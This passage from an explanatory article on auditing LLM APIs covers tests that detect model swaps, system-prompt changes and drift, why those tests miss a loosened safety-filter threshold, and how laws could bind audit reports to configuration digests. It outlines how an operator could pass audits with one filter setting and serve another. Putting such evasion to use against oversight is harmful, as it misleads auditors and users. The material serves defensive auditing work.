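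Mei and colleagues count an ordinary default system prompt as an acceptable variation, but their test still flagged a service that openly adds its own prompt. It did so in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. This is a false alarm for someone trying to detect a cheaper model, but useful to someone who wants to know whether the prompt has changed. The test can't show whether the added prompt makes the model more or less careful.

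#### Watching one service over time

Both tests require a copy of the model, so they don't work when the owner keeps the weights private. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid needing a copy by comparing a service with its own earlier behaviour. At the lowest temperature, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, and even a tiny change in the model can alter how often each one appears.

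To find such prompts, the researchers send each random input three times and keep any that produce different first tokens. They record how often each token appears, then repeat the measurement later. For most of the services they tried, they found the prompts in fewer than 1,500 requests. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests, which makes frequent checks affordable. The researchers hope to detect changes to system prompts, among other things, and cite the Grok incidents as a reason. An alarm shows only that something has changed, which could be a new prompt, a new model or an update to the servers.

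#### Why these tests miss a changed threshold

All three methods rely mainly on ordinary or random prompts. Replicas with thresholds of 0.80 and 0.99 treat a prompt that scores 0.10 the same way, so their answers don't show which threshold is set. A tester would have to send prompts that score between 0.80 and 0.99, much like the test prompts in a startup check. Outsiders usually can't see the scores, and repeated harmful requests may get their accounts blocked. They would also face the sampling problem, because only one replica in 200 has drifted.

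Attestation can reveal a threshold of 0.99 without anyone sending a harmful prompt, but it can't reveal that an approved filter works badly or that an outside service has swapped the model behind it. Behavioral tests can reveal those problems, so an auditor with access to both kinds of evidence should use both.

### Legal requirements

Schnabl and colleagues write that several laws and policy initiatives already require audits of AI systems, but that these audits rely on contracts or manual procedures. Their suggestion that future legislation "might consider" endorsing methods such as theirs is a recommendation, not a description of an existing duty. The EU AI Act rule that Asokan quotes as an example concerns the statistical properties of datasets, not the settings on a running server.

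If a law required only a test report, an operator could run the tests with a threshold of 0.80, submit the report and then serve customers with a threshold of 0.99. To prevent this, the law could require the report to include the configuration digest, and require the operator to show that its replicas load the configuration with that digest. The law would also need rules for changes to the digest. As with emergency approvals, it could let operators tighten a filter immediately and submit new test results within a fixed period, but require them to run the tests before loosening it.
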